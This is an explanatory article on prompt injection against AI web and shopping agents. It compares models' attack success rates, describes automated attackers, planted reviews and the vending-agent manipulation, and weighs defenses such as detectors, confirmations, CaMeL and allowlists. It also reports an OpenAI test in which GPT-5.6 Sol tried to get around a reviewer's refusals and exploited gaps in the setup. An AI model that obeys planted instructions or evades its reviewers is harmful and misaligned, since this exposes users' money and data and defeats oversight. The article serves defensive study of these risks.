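When successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios, most users face less risk than the average suggests, but users whose tasks resemble a weak scenario face more. In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 controlled a computer through its screen while an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%, all in the same scenario. If the scenarios had been equally weak, the successes would have been spread across about nine of them. Each attempt in the vulnerable scenario had a 7.5% chance of success, so an attacker who found it would have succeeded 14 times as often as the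 average.

### Which results can be compared

Anthropic also ran Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks on other companies' models through those companies' public services, which may have included safeguards. These results are the easiest to compare because the attacks were the same for every model.

| Model | Attack success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
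| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic treats its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable, because competitors had practiced on that model when they wrote the attacks.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra. This test also came from Gray Swan, but the figure isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0% because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks, some from a later competition, and tested Astra with safeguards switched on. The larger set was probably harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 27.0% in OpenAI's test and 20.0% in Anthropic's. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's test, and Opus 5's was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's.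 This suggests that Opus 5 was more resistant than Astra, provided the ratios would hold on a different set of attacks.

Results from successive system cards don't form a reliable trend either. VentureBeat reports that in February, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment with no safeguards. In Anthropic's July coding test, 7.03% of attempts against the later Opus 4.8 succeeded. The increase is more likely due to stronger attacks than to a weaker model.

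PromptArmor's FrontierBreach test of November 2026 is the best available comparison of the newest models. Gemini 4 Carbon did better than GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 did worst of the three, failing 10% of the time. An earlier version, Fable 5, had failed only 2.8% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

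PromptArmor sells defenses against prompt injection and benefits from results that make models look inadequate, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models and benefit when they look secure. The results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and attacks. FrontierBreach does give good reason to doubt that a model's rank on one benchmark will hold on another.

A new release can also be less resistant than the one before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI found lower resistance to jailbreaks in both November models and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get forbidden help, so this does not show that planted instructions work better on GPT-6.2 Astra. The drop is still a reason for a company to repeat its security tests before moving an agent to a new model.

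### The 86% that did not measure theft

The most quoted figure for the weakness of web agents, 86%, comes from WASP, a benchmark that Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues published in 2025. Agents worked on copies of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab, where the attacker could do only what an ordinary user can, such as write a post or open an issue. The researchers separately counted how often an agent began to follow the planted instruction and how often it achieved the attacker's goal.

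Agents began to follow the attacker's instruction in up to 86% of runs but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Many failed partway because the goal took several steps and the agents were not very good at using websites. The researchers called this "security by incompetence".

Partial diversion still matters because an agent that has followed a stranger's link may already have disclosed something, and a more capable agent with the same weakness would finish more of the attacks it started. But the 86% figure is not the share of attacks that stole data or took over an account, and it comes from tests of models that are now well over a year old.

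### Zero out of 129

Anthropic's 2026 browser test used 129 environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the planted text, and gave the attacker ten attempts in each. A program checked whether each attack had worked. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before acting.

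| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Environments breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 |

Auto mode adds two safeguards to the model. The first, which Anthropic calls probes, inspects what the agent has fetched and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. The second, a classifier, then checks what the agent is about to do and blocks dangerous actions. The zero result therefore applies to the whole product, and a developer who builds an agent on Opus 5 without such safeguards should not expect it.

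The 3.70% does not measure a normal customer's risk either. Anthropic ran the test inside Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, which uses the probes even when auto mode is off. The browser test did not include the setting with probes on and auto mode off.

Zero breaches in 129 environments also do not rule out a small breach rate. If the environments were a random sample of the situations an agent meets, an agent with a true breach rate of 2.3% would have a one-in-twenty chance of recording no breaches. The sample was not random, because Anthropic picked strong attacks and made sure the agent saw them. Ordinary web use should therefore be much safer, but attackers who study auto mode itself may find something the red-teamers missed.

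In the column without safeguards, results on one kind of test poorly predict results on another. Mythos 5 was almost as resistant as Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in the browser it failed about eight times as often as Opus 5. Sonnet 5 was less resistant than both on Gray Swan's benchmark but the most resistant of all in the browser. Reasoning before acting had no consistent effect. With reasoning, Opus 4.8's failure rate fell from 17.44% to 7.03% when coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

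### Training against an automated attacker

Developers have made models more resistant partly by training them on attacks that another model writes. OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). GPT-Red wrote attacks on a group of defending models and earned a reward whenever one of them broke a higher-priority instruction. As the defenders learned to resist, GPT-Red had to find new approaches, so both sides improved. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate planted instructions for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that criminals can't use its ability to write attacks.

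An automated attacker can search far more widely than people. The Decoder reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. One of its techniques worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next generation improved again. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol improved less. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figure, which implies that 2.87% of the attacks succeeded, nearly 14 times Astra's rate.

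A model that has trained on GPT-Red's attacks has an advantage when GPT-Red is also the examiner. The three GPT-5.6 models show how far this can distort a comparison:

| Model | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, average success | Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |

The model that looks safest in OpenAI's test was the easiest to fool with attacks people wrote for a competition. The differences in the middle column are small, but a customer who relied on them would have chosen the wrong model. Gray Swan's test supports a more cautious version of OpenAI's claim, since GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in that test.

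Training works best against the kinds of attack that the trainers thought of or their attacker discovered. An adaptive attacker looks for other kinds by watching how a defense responds and changing the next attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the defenses' inventors had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic cites this work when it warns that testing against fixed sets of attacks can give false confidence.

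The warning also applies to Gray Swan's benchmark, because its attacks were finished before anyone tried them on Opus 5. Anthropic's coding test came closer to a real contest because its attacker improved by practicing on earlier models. Its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.56% of the time in 13 of 40 scenarios. The attacker in the screen-control test trained directly on the test scenarios. The image attack by Chen, Tsai and colleagues did much better than either automated attacker. After up to 1,600 attempts, it made the older Opus 4.7 call a chosen tool in 47% of cases.

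Testers often give their attackers more help than a criminal would have. The attacker OpenAI built to test its Atlas browser could send a draft to a simulator and read the target agent's reasoning and actions before settling on a final text. Anthropic calls its test conditions deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent and risk getting caught each time they try. But a criminal who can imitate the setup well enough can buy access to the same model and practice in private.

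Resistance can also make agents less useful. The models that Dhouib and colleagues studied sometimes learned to stop at legitimate instructions, such as a website's request for an emailed code. OpenAI says it trains for both resistance and success on ordinary tasks, which should reduce the problem. Attack success rate alone does not show whether this works, because an agent that refused to do anything would score zero.

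### Checking what comes in and what goes out

A detector can inspect the text before the model reads it or the action before the harness carries it out. If a kettle review contains an instruction to send the user's address to a stranger, a check on the text might flag the instruction because a review should contain a customer's opinion. If it doesn't, a check on the action might flag the attempt to send the address because the agent has no reason to send it to anyone while shopping for a kettle.

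If each check missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. Anthropic designed auto mode's layers to fail independently, and its browser results are consistent with that. But some attacks could be hard for both checks to catch. For example, an attacker could gain a sale by posting a review that praises another seller's kettle. The review contains no instructions, and the user asked the agent to buy a kettle, so no step looks dangerous.

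Checks on incoming text seem to work better for code than for screens. In the July tests, probes reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% when the model controlled a computer through its screen. Opus 5 without reasoning followed the same pattern. Its rate fell from 0.41% to 0.18% in coding but barely changed on screens, from 0.39% to 0.43%. Hostile text may be harder to find in a picture of a screen than in a file.

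A check on actions also has to work when the agent tries to get around it. Codex uses a second model to review certain commands that would run outside its sandbox. OpenAI tested what its models did after this reviewer rejected a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by submitting a similar command, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps that the testers had left in the setup. GPT-6 Astra did not try in any run. No attacker was involved in these tests, but an agent that tries to get around refusals would be just as troublesome if its goal came from a planted instruction.

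### Asking the user

The simplest check on an agent's action is to ask the person whose money or data is at stake. OpenAI gives its agents a written confirmation policy that lists when they must stop and get approval, such as before purchases and certain messages. It measured the policy's effect in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. The tests covered agents' own mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks.

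| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy helped the careless model a great deal and the careful one only a little. It worked best for payments, which are easy to recognize. It had no measurable effect on how often Astra sent data to the wrong place, perhaps because an agent doesn't ask when it has misjudged who may see a file.

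Because the policy is an instruction to the model, it works only when the model recognizes that it applies and follows it. A developer can instead build the pause into the harness, so that no payment goes through until the user presses a button, even if the model has been misled. TechRepublic recommends mandatory approval for payments, the use of passwords, data exports, changes to access rights and destructive operations.

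Users tire of approval requests. Suppose an agent makes 40 requests a working day, or about 10,000 a year, and one of them comes from an attacker. The other 9,999 are harmless, so the user will probably have stopped reading carefully by the time the attacker's request arrives. Each added confirmation makes the others slightly less effective, so asking about payments but not about every click is as much a security measure as a convenience.

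A confirmation also protects the user only if it shows what will happen. When Choi and colleagues tricked Claude in Chrome into pressing the wrong button, the extension asked for permission but did not identify the button. For the kettle, the harness could take the seller, price and delivery address directly from the checkout and show them to the user. If a deceived model wrote the message instead, its description of the purchase would probably be wrong.

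### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Training, detectors and confirmations are meant to stop an attack from succeeding. Designers can also assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what it can do next.

Simple rules in ordinary code can limit the damage when an agent is manipulated. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack Vendy, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in one of the company's offices. According to TechRepublic, GPT-Red persuaded Vendy to cut its prices, offer an item worth over $100 for 50 cents, and cancel someone else's order. A minimum price for each item would have stopped the 50-cent offer, and a rule that customers can cancel only their own orders would have stopped the cancellation, however persuasive GPT-Red was. More generally, TechRepublic recommends that the application check every action against what the logged-in user is allowed to do.

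An agent whose job requires broad access is harder to limit. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent should not combine all three of exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or send information out. For the kettle, a developer could split the job between two agents. One reads the listings and recommends a product but has no access to the user's account. The other buys whichever product the user picks and never sees the reviews. A planted review can still distort the recommendation, but it cannot affect the account. The user loses some convenience because she has to choose the product herself.

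The rule suits an email assistant less well because users want it to read messages from strangers, search their private mail and send replies, which requires all three properties. Taking one away makes the assistant much less useful, so the developer falls back on asking users for approval and has to deal with them tiring of the requests.

Other researchers have tried to keep all three properties and control how information moves between them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Applied to the kettle, it would work roughly like this:

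1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that searches the shop, collects names and prices, picks a kettle under £40 and buys it.
2. A separate reading model, which has no tools, extracts the names and prices from the pages.
3. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks this record against fixed rules. One rule might allow the agent to send the user's address only to the shop she named.

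The planning model never receives the reviews, so an instruction hidden in one cannot add a step to the program. At worst, the reading model follows the instruction and returns a false name or price, and the rules limit where that value can go. Because this protection does not depend on either model recognizing an attack, the researchers can prove that certain attacks will fail, which even a very low attack success rate would not prove.

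On AgentDojo, a common set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with this protection, while an undefended agent completed 84%. That loss is modest, but its size depends heavily on the agent and the tasks. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, a defense that, like CaMeL, tracked the origin of data cut the agent's success on ordinary tasks by more than half.

The loss is largest where an agent has to read before it can plan. A coding agent that installs a project needs to follow its README, and a planner without access to the README cannot plan those steps. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. If the rules are strict, the agent interrupts the user with requests for exceptions, which brings back the fatigue. Looser rules let more attacks through.

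Controlling the flow of information also does not protect an agent from a plausible lie, such as a review that falsely reports a failed safety test. CaMeL's inventors acknowledge that it does not prevent attacks that only distort text, such as one that causes an agent to summarize an email misleadingly.

### Can the problem be solved?

In December 2025, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were both pessimistic about whether prompt injection could be solved. Fortune reported that OpenAI compared it to scams and social engineering and expected that it would probably never go away completely. David C of the NCSC based his pessimism on the design of language models. Seven months later, The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 might have solved the problem for browsers.

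The 2026 results do not refute the NCSC's argument, which did not predict how often attacks would succeed. Models still receive a planted review in the same sequence as the user's request, and they can fail to apply the resistance they have learned. None of the models in Anthropic's tables reached zero successful attacks in the browser without outside safeguards. Opus 5 with auto mode did, but the test covered a limited number of attacks, and Anthropic was still setting up a bug bounty to pay outsiders to attack the model when it published the card.

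OpenAI's comparison with scams has also held up, though it now sounds less alarming. Banks have never eliminated card fraud, but people use cards every day because fraud is rare and the bank usually covers the loss. Similarly, an agent that fails once in 500 strong attacks may be acceptable for small purchases, particularly if it has a spending limit and the shop gives refunds. If the agent can access a company's bank account or its customers' medical records, even one successful attack may be unacceptable, and a determined attacker can make far more than 500 attempts.

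An attack aimed at many people can also succeed many times even when the average failure rate is low, because copies of one model share the same weak spots. If a text fools a shopping agent 7.5% of the time, as in the one scenario that Opus 5 failed, an attacker who placed it in front of 100,000 such agents in the same situation could expect about 7,500 successes. The developer could then correct the fault for everyone, but only after somebody noticed it, and small thefts from people who never saw the page may go unnoticed for a long time.

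Part of the problem may be completely solvable, though with trade-offs. Systems such as CaMeL can guarantee that untrusted text will not trigger certain actions, provided the rules are correct and the task can be planned in advance. No comparable guarantee is in sight for an agent that must follow instructions it reads or judge which of two reviews is honest.

Users also don't benefit equally from progress in the best models. Given up to 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded more than 20 times as often against GPT-5.6 Luna as against Claude Opus 5, released the same summer. In PromptArmor's November test, most attacks on Grok 4.5 succeeded. People who use a shopping agent often don't know which model it runs on, or whether the company behind it has paid for the safeguards that produced the zero result.

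## Openness against central control

An agent allowed to read any web page can compare every shop that sells kettles, but any of those pages may contain a planted instruction. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting the agent to approved sites. The agent then misses some good offers, and its user depends on whoever approves the sites.

### Zittrain's warning

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, described a similar choice for personal computers. He calls a technology generative if outsiders can build on it and share the results without asking its makers. The PC and the internet both had this quality, and amateurs used them to invent many of the things people now do online. Zittrain expected the same openness to provoke a reaction:

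1. A computer that runs anyone's programs also runs malicious ones. Repairing the flaws in one operating system does not change this.
2. As attacks become more common, users start to value stability over openness.
3. Companies and regulators that already wanted more control respond with locked-down machines and services.
4. Payments become safer, but newcomers can no longer put an untried idea in front of a large audience.

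In a comment on the article, David Post restates the argument and stresses that manufacturers would gladly supply the closed systems.

Zittrain thought that rejecting every compromise would lead to a worse lockdown, and he suggested some middle paths. One was software that tells users how a new program has behaved on other people's machines. Another was a computer with a "safe" mode for trusted programs and an "experimental" mode for everything else. In his later book, hosted by Yupnet, he calls these the Green and Red machines. He also observes that when a company locks down its employees' computers, they start calling to ask for permission instead of help.

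The programmer Richard Stallman, in *The Problem Is Software Controlled By Its Developer*, agreed that people should keep general-purpose computers but saw no sign of a mass rush away from them. He wrote that most users ignored the security problem, and that a machine that can only browse the web would not protect its owner from phishing.

Both men were partly right. Many people now rely on phones whose makers review the apps, though probably as much for convenience as out of fear. But those phones still open any web page, because reading a page is much less dangerous than running a stranger's program. Reading is riskier for an agent, so a lockdown designed to protect agents would have to cover reviews, blogs and forum posts, which the lockdown of phones mostly left alone.

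### From permissions to allowlists

The table lists the main ways to control what an agent reads, roughly from mild to strict.

| Measure | Who decides | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission for each site | The user | Visits to sites she does not recognize | Planted text on a site she approves |
| Blocklist or pre-checked index | The agent's developer or a search company | Known hostile pages | New, changed or cloaked pages |
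| Reputation scores | Whoever calculates them | Sites with a bad record | Strangers' posts on respected sites |
| Labels for content meant for AI | Site owners, following a shared standard | Misunderstandings on honest sites | Attackers who omit or misuse the label |
| Signed identities | Agent companies, and the sites that accept them | Impersonation | Hostile text from a correctly identified source |
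| Reviewed directory of add-ons | The directory's operator | Add-ons that reviewers recognize as malicious | Disguised add-ons and later changes |
| Strict allowlist | The developer, an employer or the user | Every site that is not on the list | Strangers' words on listed sites |

Some browser agents already ask the user for permission before they act on a site. This leaves the decision with the person who bears the risk, but she usually has only the site's name to go on. She would readily approve a large shop, even if one of its pages contained a review planted by an attacker.

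A blocklist needs no effort from the user and can protect all of a company's customers within minutes. An attacker can get around it by registering a new domain name, as the Pravda network keeps doing. With a pre-checked index, the agent receives only pages that a company has already fetched and scanned. The index would leave out a fake shop registered that morning, but it would also miss any price an honest shop had changed since the last scan.

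*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin and colleagues, proposes reputation scores and labels among other remedies. The Decoder's summary, *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, describes proposals at three levels. Developers would train models on hostile examples and add filters for sources, content and output. The web would get standards that flag content meant for AI, along with reputation systems and source information that an agent can verify. Lawmakers would settle who is responsible when an agent causes harm.

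The web-wide measures were still proposals in March 2026. Labels are the closest to existing practice, because hundreds of thousands of sites publish an llms.txt file for AI readers. An attacker can publish one too, so a label cannot show that a text is safe. A more useful standard might have online shops mark which parts of a page they wrote and which came from sellers or reviewers. Shops already have this information, which agents now have to guess from the layout and wording.

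Reputation helped mail companies fight spam, and it could hinder newly registered scam sites. But a legitimate new site has no record either, and a criminal can buy an old domain that has one. Franklin and colleagues also warn of attackers who invent many agent identities to gain undue influence over collective decisions. A reputation system that counted reports from agents would be an obvious target for such attackers.

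Some add-on directories already review what they list, though malicious skills still get through. Review works far better for a directory than it could for the web, because a directory holds only thousands of items and controls what it distributes.

### Proof of identity

Websites have been able to prove their identity for decades. When a browser or agent opens an encrypted connection, it checks a certificate that ties the connection to the site's domain name, which prevents an impostor from answering in the site's place. The certificate does not show that the domain belongs to the company the user has in mind, so the fake DeBank site could have had a valid certificate for its own address.

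Agents have mostly identified themselves by sending a name, which anyone can copy. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that engineers have been developing since 2025, replaces the bare name with a digital signature. It works roughly as follows:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own domain.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign part of each request it sends.
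3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only someone with the secret key could have made it.

The signature proves which company sent the request, but not that a user authorized the task or that nobody has deceived the agent. Sites could still use it to admit agents they trust and refuse impostors without relying on lists of network addresses. They could also trace a misbehaving agent to a company that can fix it.

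The agent's user may gain less from disclosure. Franklin and colleagues point out that if agents had to disclose their identity, hostile sites could serve each one a tailored attack. Text prepared for one company's model often works less well on another's, so knowing which agent has arrived helps an attacker. The operator of an honest agent also has little reason to have it sign its requests if the signature only makes it easier to block.

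### Amazon and the agents it refused

That last problem is at the center of Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser and its optional agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Before Comet's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity released the Assistant without a label that would have identified it as an agent and let Amazon block it.

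Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), on March 9 a district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have barred the Assistant from customers' accounts while the case continued. The court reasoned that Amazon had not authorized the access, even if its customers had.

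A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended the injunction and then overturned it on August 4. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how this law applies to agents. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, for these reasons:

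- The law punishes a person or company that "accesses" a computer without authorization, which means gaining entry to it.
- Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. The browser on the user's computer did.
- The Assistant is a tool and not a person, so the one who gained access was the user.
- The statute is mainly a criminal one, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favor. Amazon's reading might also have made criminals of ordinary users who helped the Assistant in.

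Amazon had argued that an agent differs from an ordinary browser because it chooses its own steps and Perplexity's servers direct it. The judges left open whether they would decide differently if evidence showed that Perplexity had more control over the Assistant.

The security evidence did not persuade the judges. Amazon's expert had listed several risks, but only one involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity replied that the expert could not fully reproduce the problems and that the company had dealt with them. The judges were weighing harm to Amazon on a limited record, not deciding whether Comet is safe for its users. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had already found a weakness in Comet's agent.

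Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling does not oblige Amazon to admit agents. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon turned to those terms. Constantin (2026) reported on September 21, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, that Amazon had filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed.

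Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorized agent had violated conditions they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

### The case for a gatekeeper

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords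 and payment methods without seeing them. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, which is an argument for having someone inspect agents before they handle other people's accounts.

Other businesses also want the power to refuse agents. News/Media Alliance (2026), an association of news publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon. A publisher may want to decide which agents read its articles, just as a shop wants to decide which agents buy from it.

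Supporters of gatekeepers can also argue that a company that approves sites or add-ons is identifiable, so it can be held accountable, and that it can quickly withdraw a dangerous item for everyone at once. On an open network, each user would have to discover the danger herself, and many could not, especially since an agent's user seldom sees the pages the agent reads.

Amazon's case does not show, however, that blocking outside agents protects customers from planted reviews. The reviews stay on the site, and Amazon's own shopping assistant presumably draws on some of the same text. The block prevents a deceived outside agent from acting in a customer's account, but the customer also loses all the help that outside agents would have given her when they weren't deceived.

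### The case against

The main objection to Amazon's position is that a company can cite security concerns to protect its sales. FindLaw reports that Perplexity claims Amazon worries more about lost advertising than about safety. Amazon disputes this and says it was concerned about a "degraded shopping experience". SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes an earlier statement in which Perplexity complained of "the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards" its users with. Amazon's motives are hard to separate because an agent that skips advertisements costs Amazon money whether or not the agent is safe.

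*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by the digital rights group EFF with Mozilla, EleutherAI and two other organizations, opposes giving companies "veto power" over how people use public pages. It notes that Amazon's assistant Rufus covers only products sold on Amazon, while Comet can compare shops. If Amazon, the world's largest company by sales, can exclude itself from the comparison, a rival's agent becomes much less useful. The brief cites an estimate that airlines' resistance to fare comparison cost travelers $7.3 billion a year. EFF was arguing for one side, and the estimate concerns a different industry, but it illustrates how much money can depend on a veto.

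The brief also discusses tools unrelated to shopping agents. If a website could forbid any tool that changes how its pages look, it could forbid screen readers and password managers. Journalists at ProPublica used automated visits to show that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many customers, and researchers used them to measure racial discrimination on Airbnb. Large companies could absorb the legal risk of building such tools, but small ones probably could not. EFF was objecting to the use of a criminal law, so its arguments are weaker against a shop that only blocks an agent by technical means.

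An agent's developer can also exclude sites by deciding which ones the agent may read. The half of Common Crawl that Khodayari and colleagues searched covered 24.8 million hosts. A list of 10,000 approved sites would include about one in 2,500 of them. A team that reviewed a thousand hosts a day would need 68 years to get through the rest, even if it checked each one only once. Any practical list will therefore favor big, established sites, and a personal blog of careful kettle reviews will be left out for reasons unrelated to safety.

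A short list is also easy to control. Zittrain warned that governments could use the new control points in Western technology for censorship and surveillance. The website of his book, The Future of the Internet, gives the example of car navigation systems whose makers altered them to eavesdrop on the people inside because law enforcement demanded it. A government that wanted to hide a news site from millions of people who use agents might need to pressure only a few companies, and few of those people would notice that a source was missing.

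Central control also lets one mistake affect many agents. If an approved plugin turns malicious, every agent that trusts the approval is exposed, as the flaw in the plugin marketplaces showed. Thousands of users making their own choices make more errors in total, but they rarely all make the same error at the same time.

### An allowlist with a comment section

A strict allowlist has these drawbacks but is supposed to offer the most safety. Suppose the kettle agent may read only the websites of the large shop, Reddit and the product safety regulator. It could not open the fake documentation pages that Zscaler found or the false DeBank site. The Columbia researchers' refrigerator attack would also have failed, because the harness would have blocked the link from Reddit to an unlisted site.

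The planted review is on the first approved site, so the list does not keep it from the agent. About a fifth of the planted texts that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl came from people other than the site's operator, and an agent can still read these whenever their host is on the list. They could account for a larger share of the remaining danger, because a careful approver would leave out many sites whose operators plant text themselves.

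Some attacks need only one site. Noma Labs' attack on GitHub's agent took place entirely on GitHub, so an allowlist containing only GitHub would have permitted every step. In the kettle example, a review can steer the agent to another seller in the same shop.

A developer could instead approve only parts of pages, so that the agent reads the shop's prices but skips the reviews. Skipping the sellers' descriptions as well would keep out most text written by strangers, but it would also discard much of what the user wants to know, such as whether the lid breaks after a month. Allowlists work well for narrow jobs whose sources the developer can name in advance, such as paying bills from six known suppliers, but poorly for shopping and research, where people usually want help finding something they do not already know.

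### Limits on actions instead of reading

Designs that limit what an agent can do avoid part of this dilemma, because nobody has to approve the pages it reads. A spending cap works equally well against a hostile page on an unknown blog or on a famous shop's site. Someone still has to set the limits, however, and shops may increasingly be the ones who do.

Shops and other services have begun to offer agents a direct interface with operations such as searching the catalog or placing an order, so that the agent does not need to use the website. OpenAI and Google have each published a protocol for this. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) tested how much protection such interfaces give. For 44 known flaws in twelve families of web applications, they built interfaces that supported each application's ordinary uses and had three commercial agents carry out attacks through these interfaces.

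With the reference interface, 91% of the flaws remained exploitable. Changing the interface design produced figures from 39% to 95%, while changing the agent moved the figure by at most 4.5 percentage points. Interfaces stopped attacks by leaving out an operation the attack needed or by limiting what the agent could enter. One design accepted a request in plain language, matched it to a fixed list of purposes, and discarded any words that did not fit. Some of the stricter designs also blocked legitimate tasks.

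The attackers in this study were malicious users giving instructions to their own agents, so the percentages do not apply to agents that a web page has deceived. The mechanism should still apply to some extent, because a deceived agent cannot perform an operation that the interface lacks. But restricting the kinds of operation available will not prevent an order for the wrong kettle, because it uses the same operation as any normal order.

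Limits on an agent's actions therefore work well against theft but poorly against bad advice. They must also restrict some reading, because requesting a page can send private data to the page's owner.

Splitting the kettle purchase between two agents resembles Zittrain's two machines. The agent that recommends a product could read anything, like the Red machine, while the agent with the user's card could deal only with a few shops, like the Green one. The allowlist would then be short and apply only at payment, where a mistake does the most harm and a small publisher loses least by being left off. For purchases, that seems better than restricting everything an agent reads.

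### Who answers for a deceived agent

If a planted review leads an agent to spend £40 at a dishonest shop, the attacker is at fault, but the user may never find him. The law on who else should pay is unsettled. Franklin and colleagues call this an accountability gap, and The Decoder lists the candidates as the agent's operator, the model's provider and the domain's owner.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* settles little of this. Smith wrote that almost no case law assigns responsibility for agents, and that the court was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as claims for negligence or other civil wrongs. EFF welcomed the conclusion that users operate the tool. But the same reasoning might hurt a user whose agent was deceived, because a shop or bank could argue that she made the purchase herself.

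Each party that might be held liable has a plausible defense. The user saw nothing suspicious and could not have inspected the page. The agent's developer can say that no known method stops every attack. The model's provider may have sold the model to a developer who left out the recommended safeguards. The shop did not write the review, and US law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post.

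According to The Decoder, Franklin and colleagues want the law to distinguish passive hostile examples from traps built as deliberate attacks, but intent can be hard to judge. A page that tells agents to send money is an easy case. A harder one is a site owner who traps scrapers on a page that never finishes loading. The page may also disable a customer's agent, and the owner could reasonably say that he was protecting his property.

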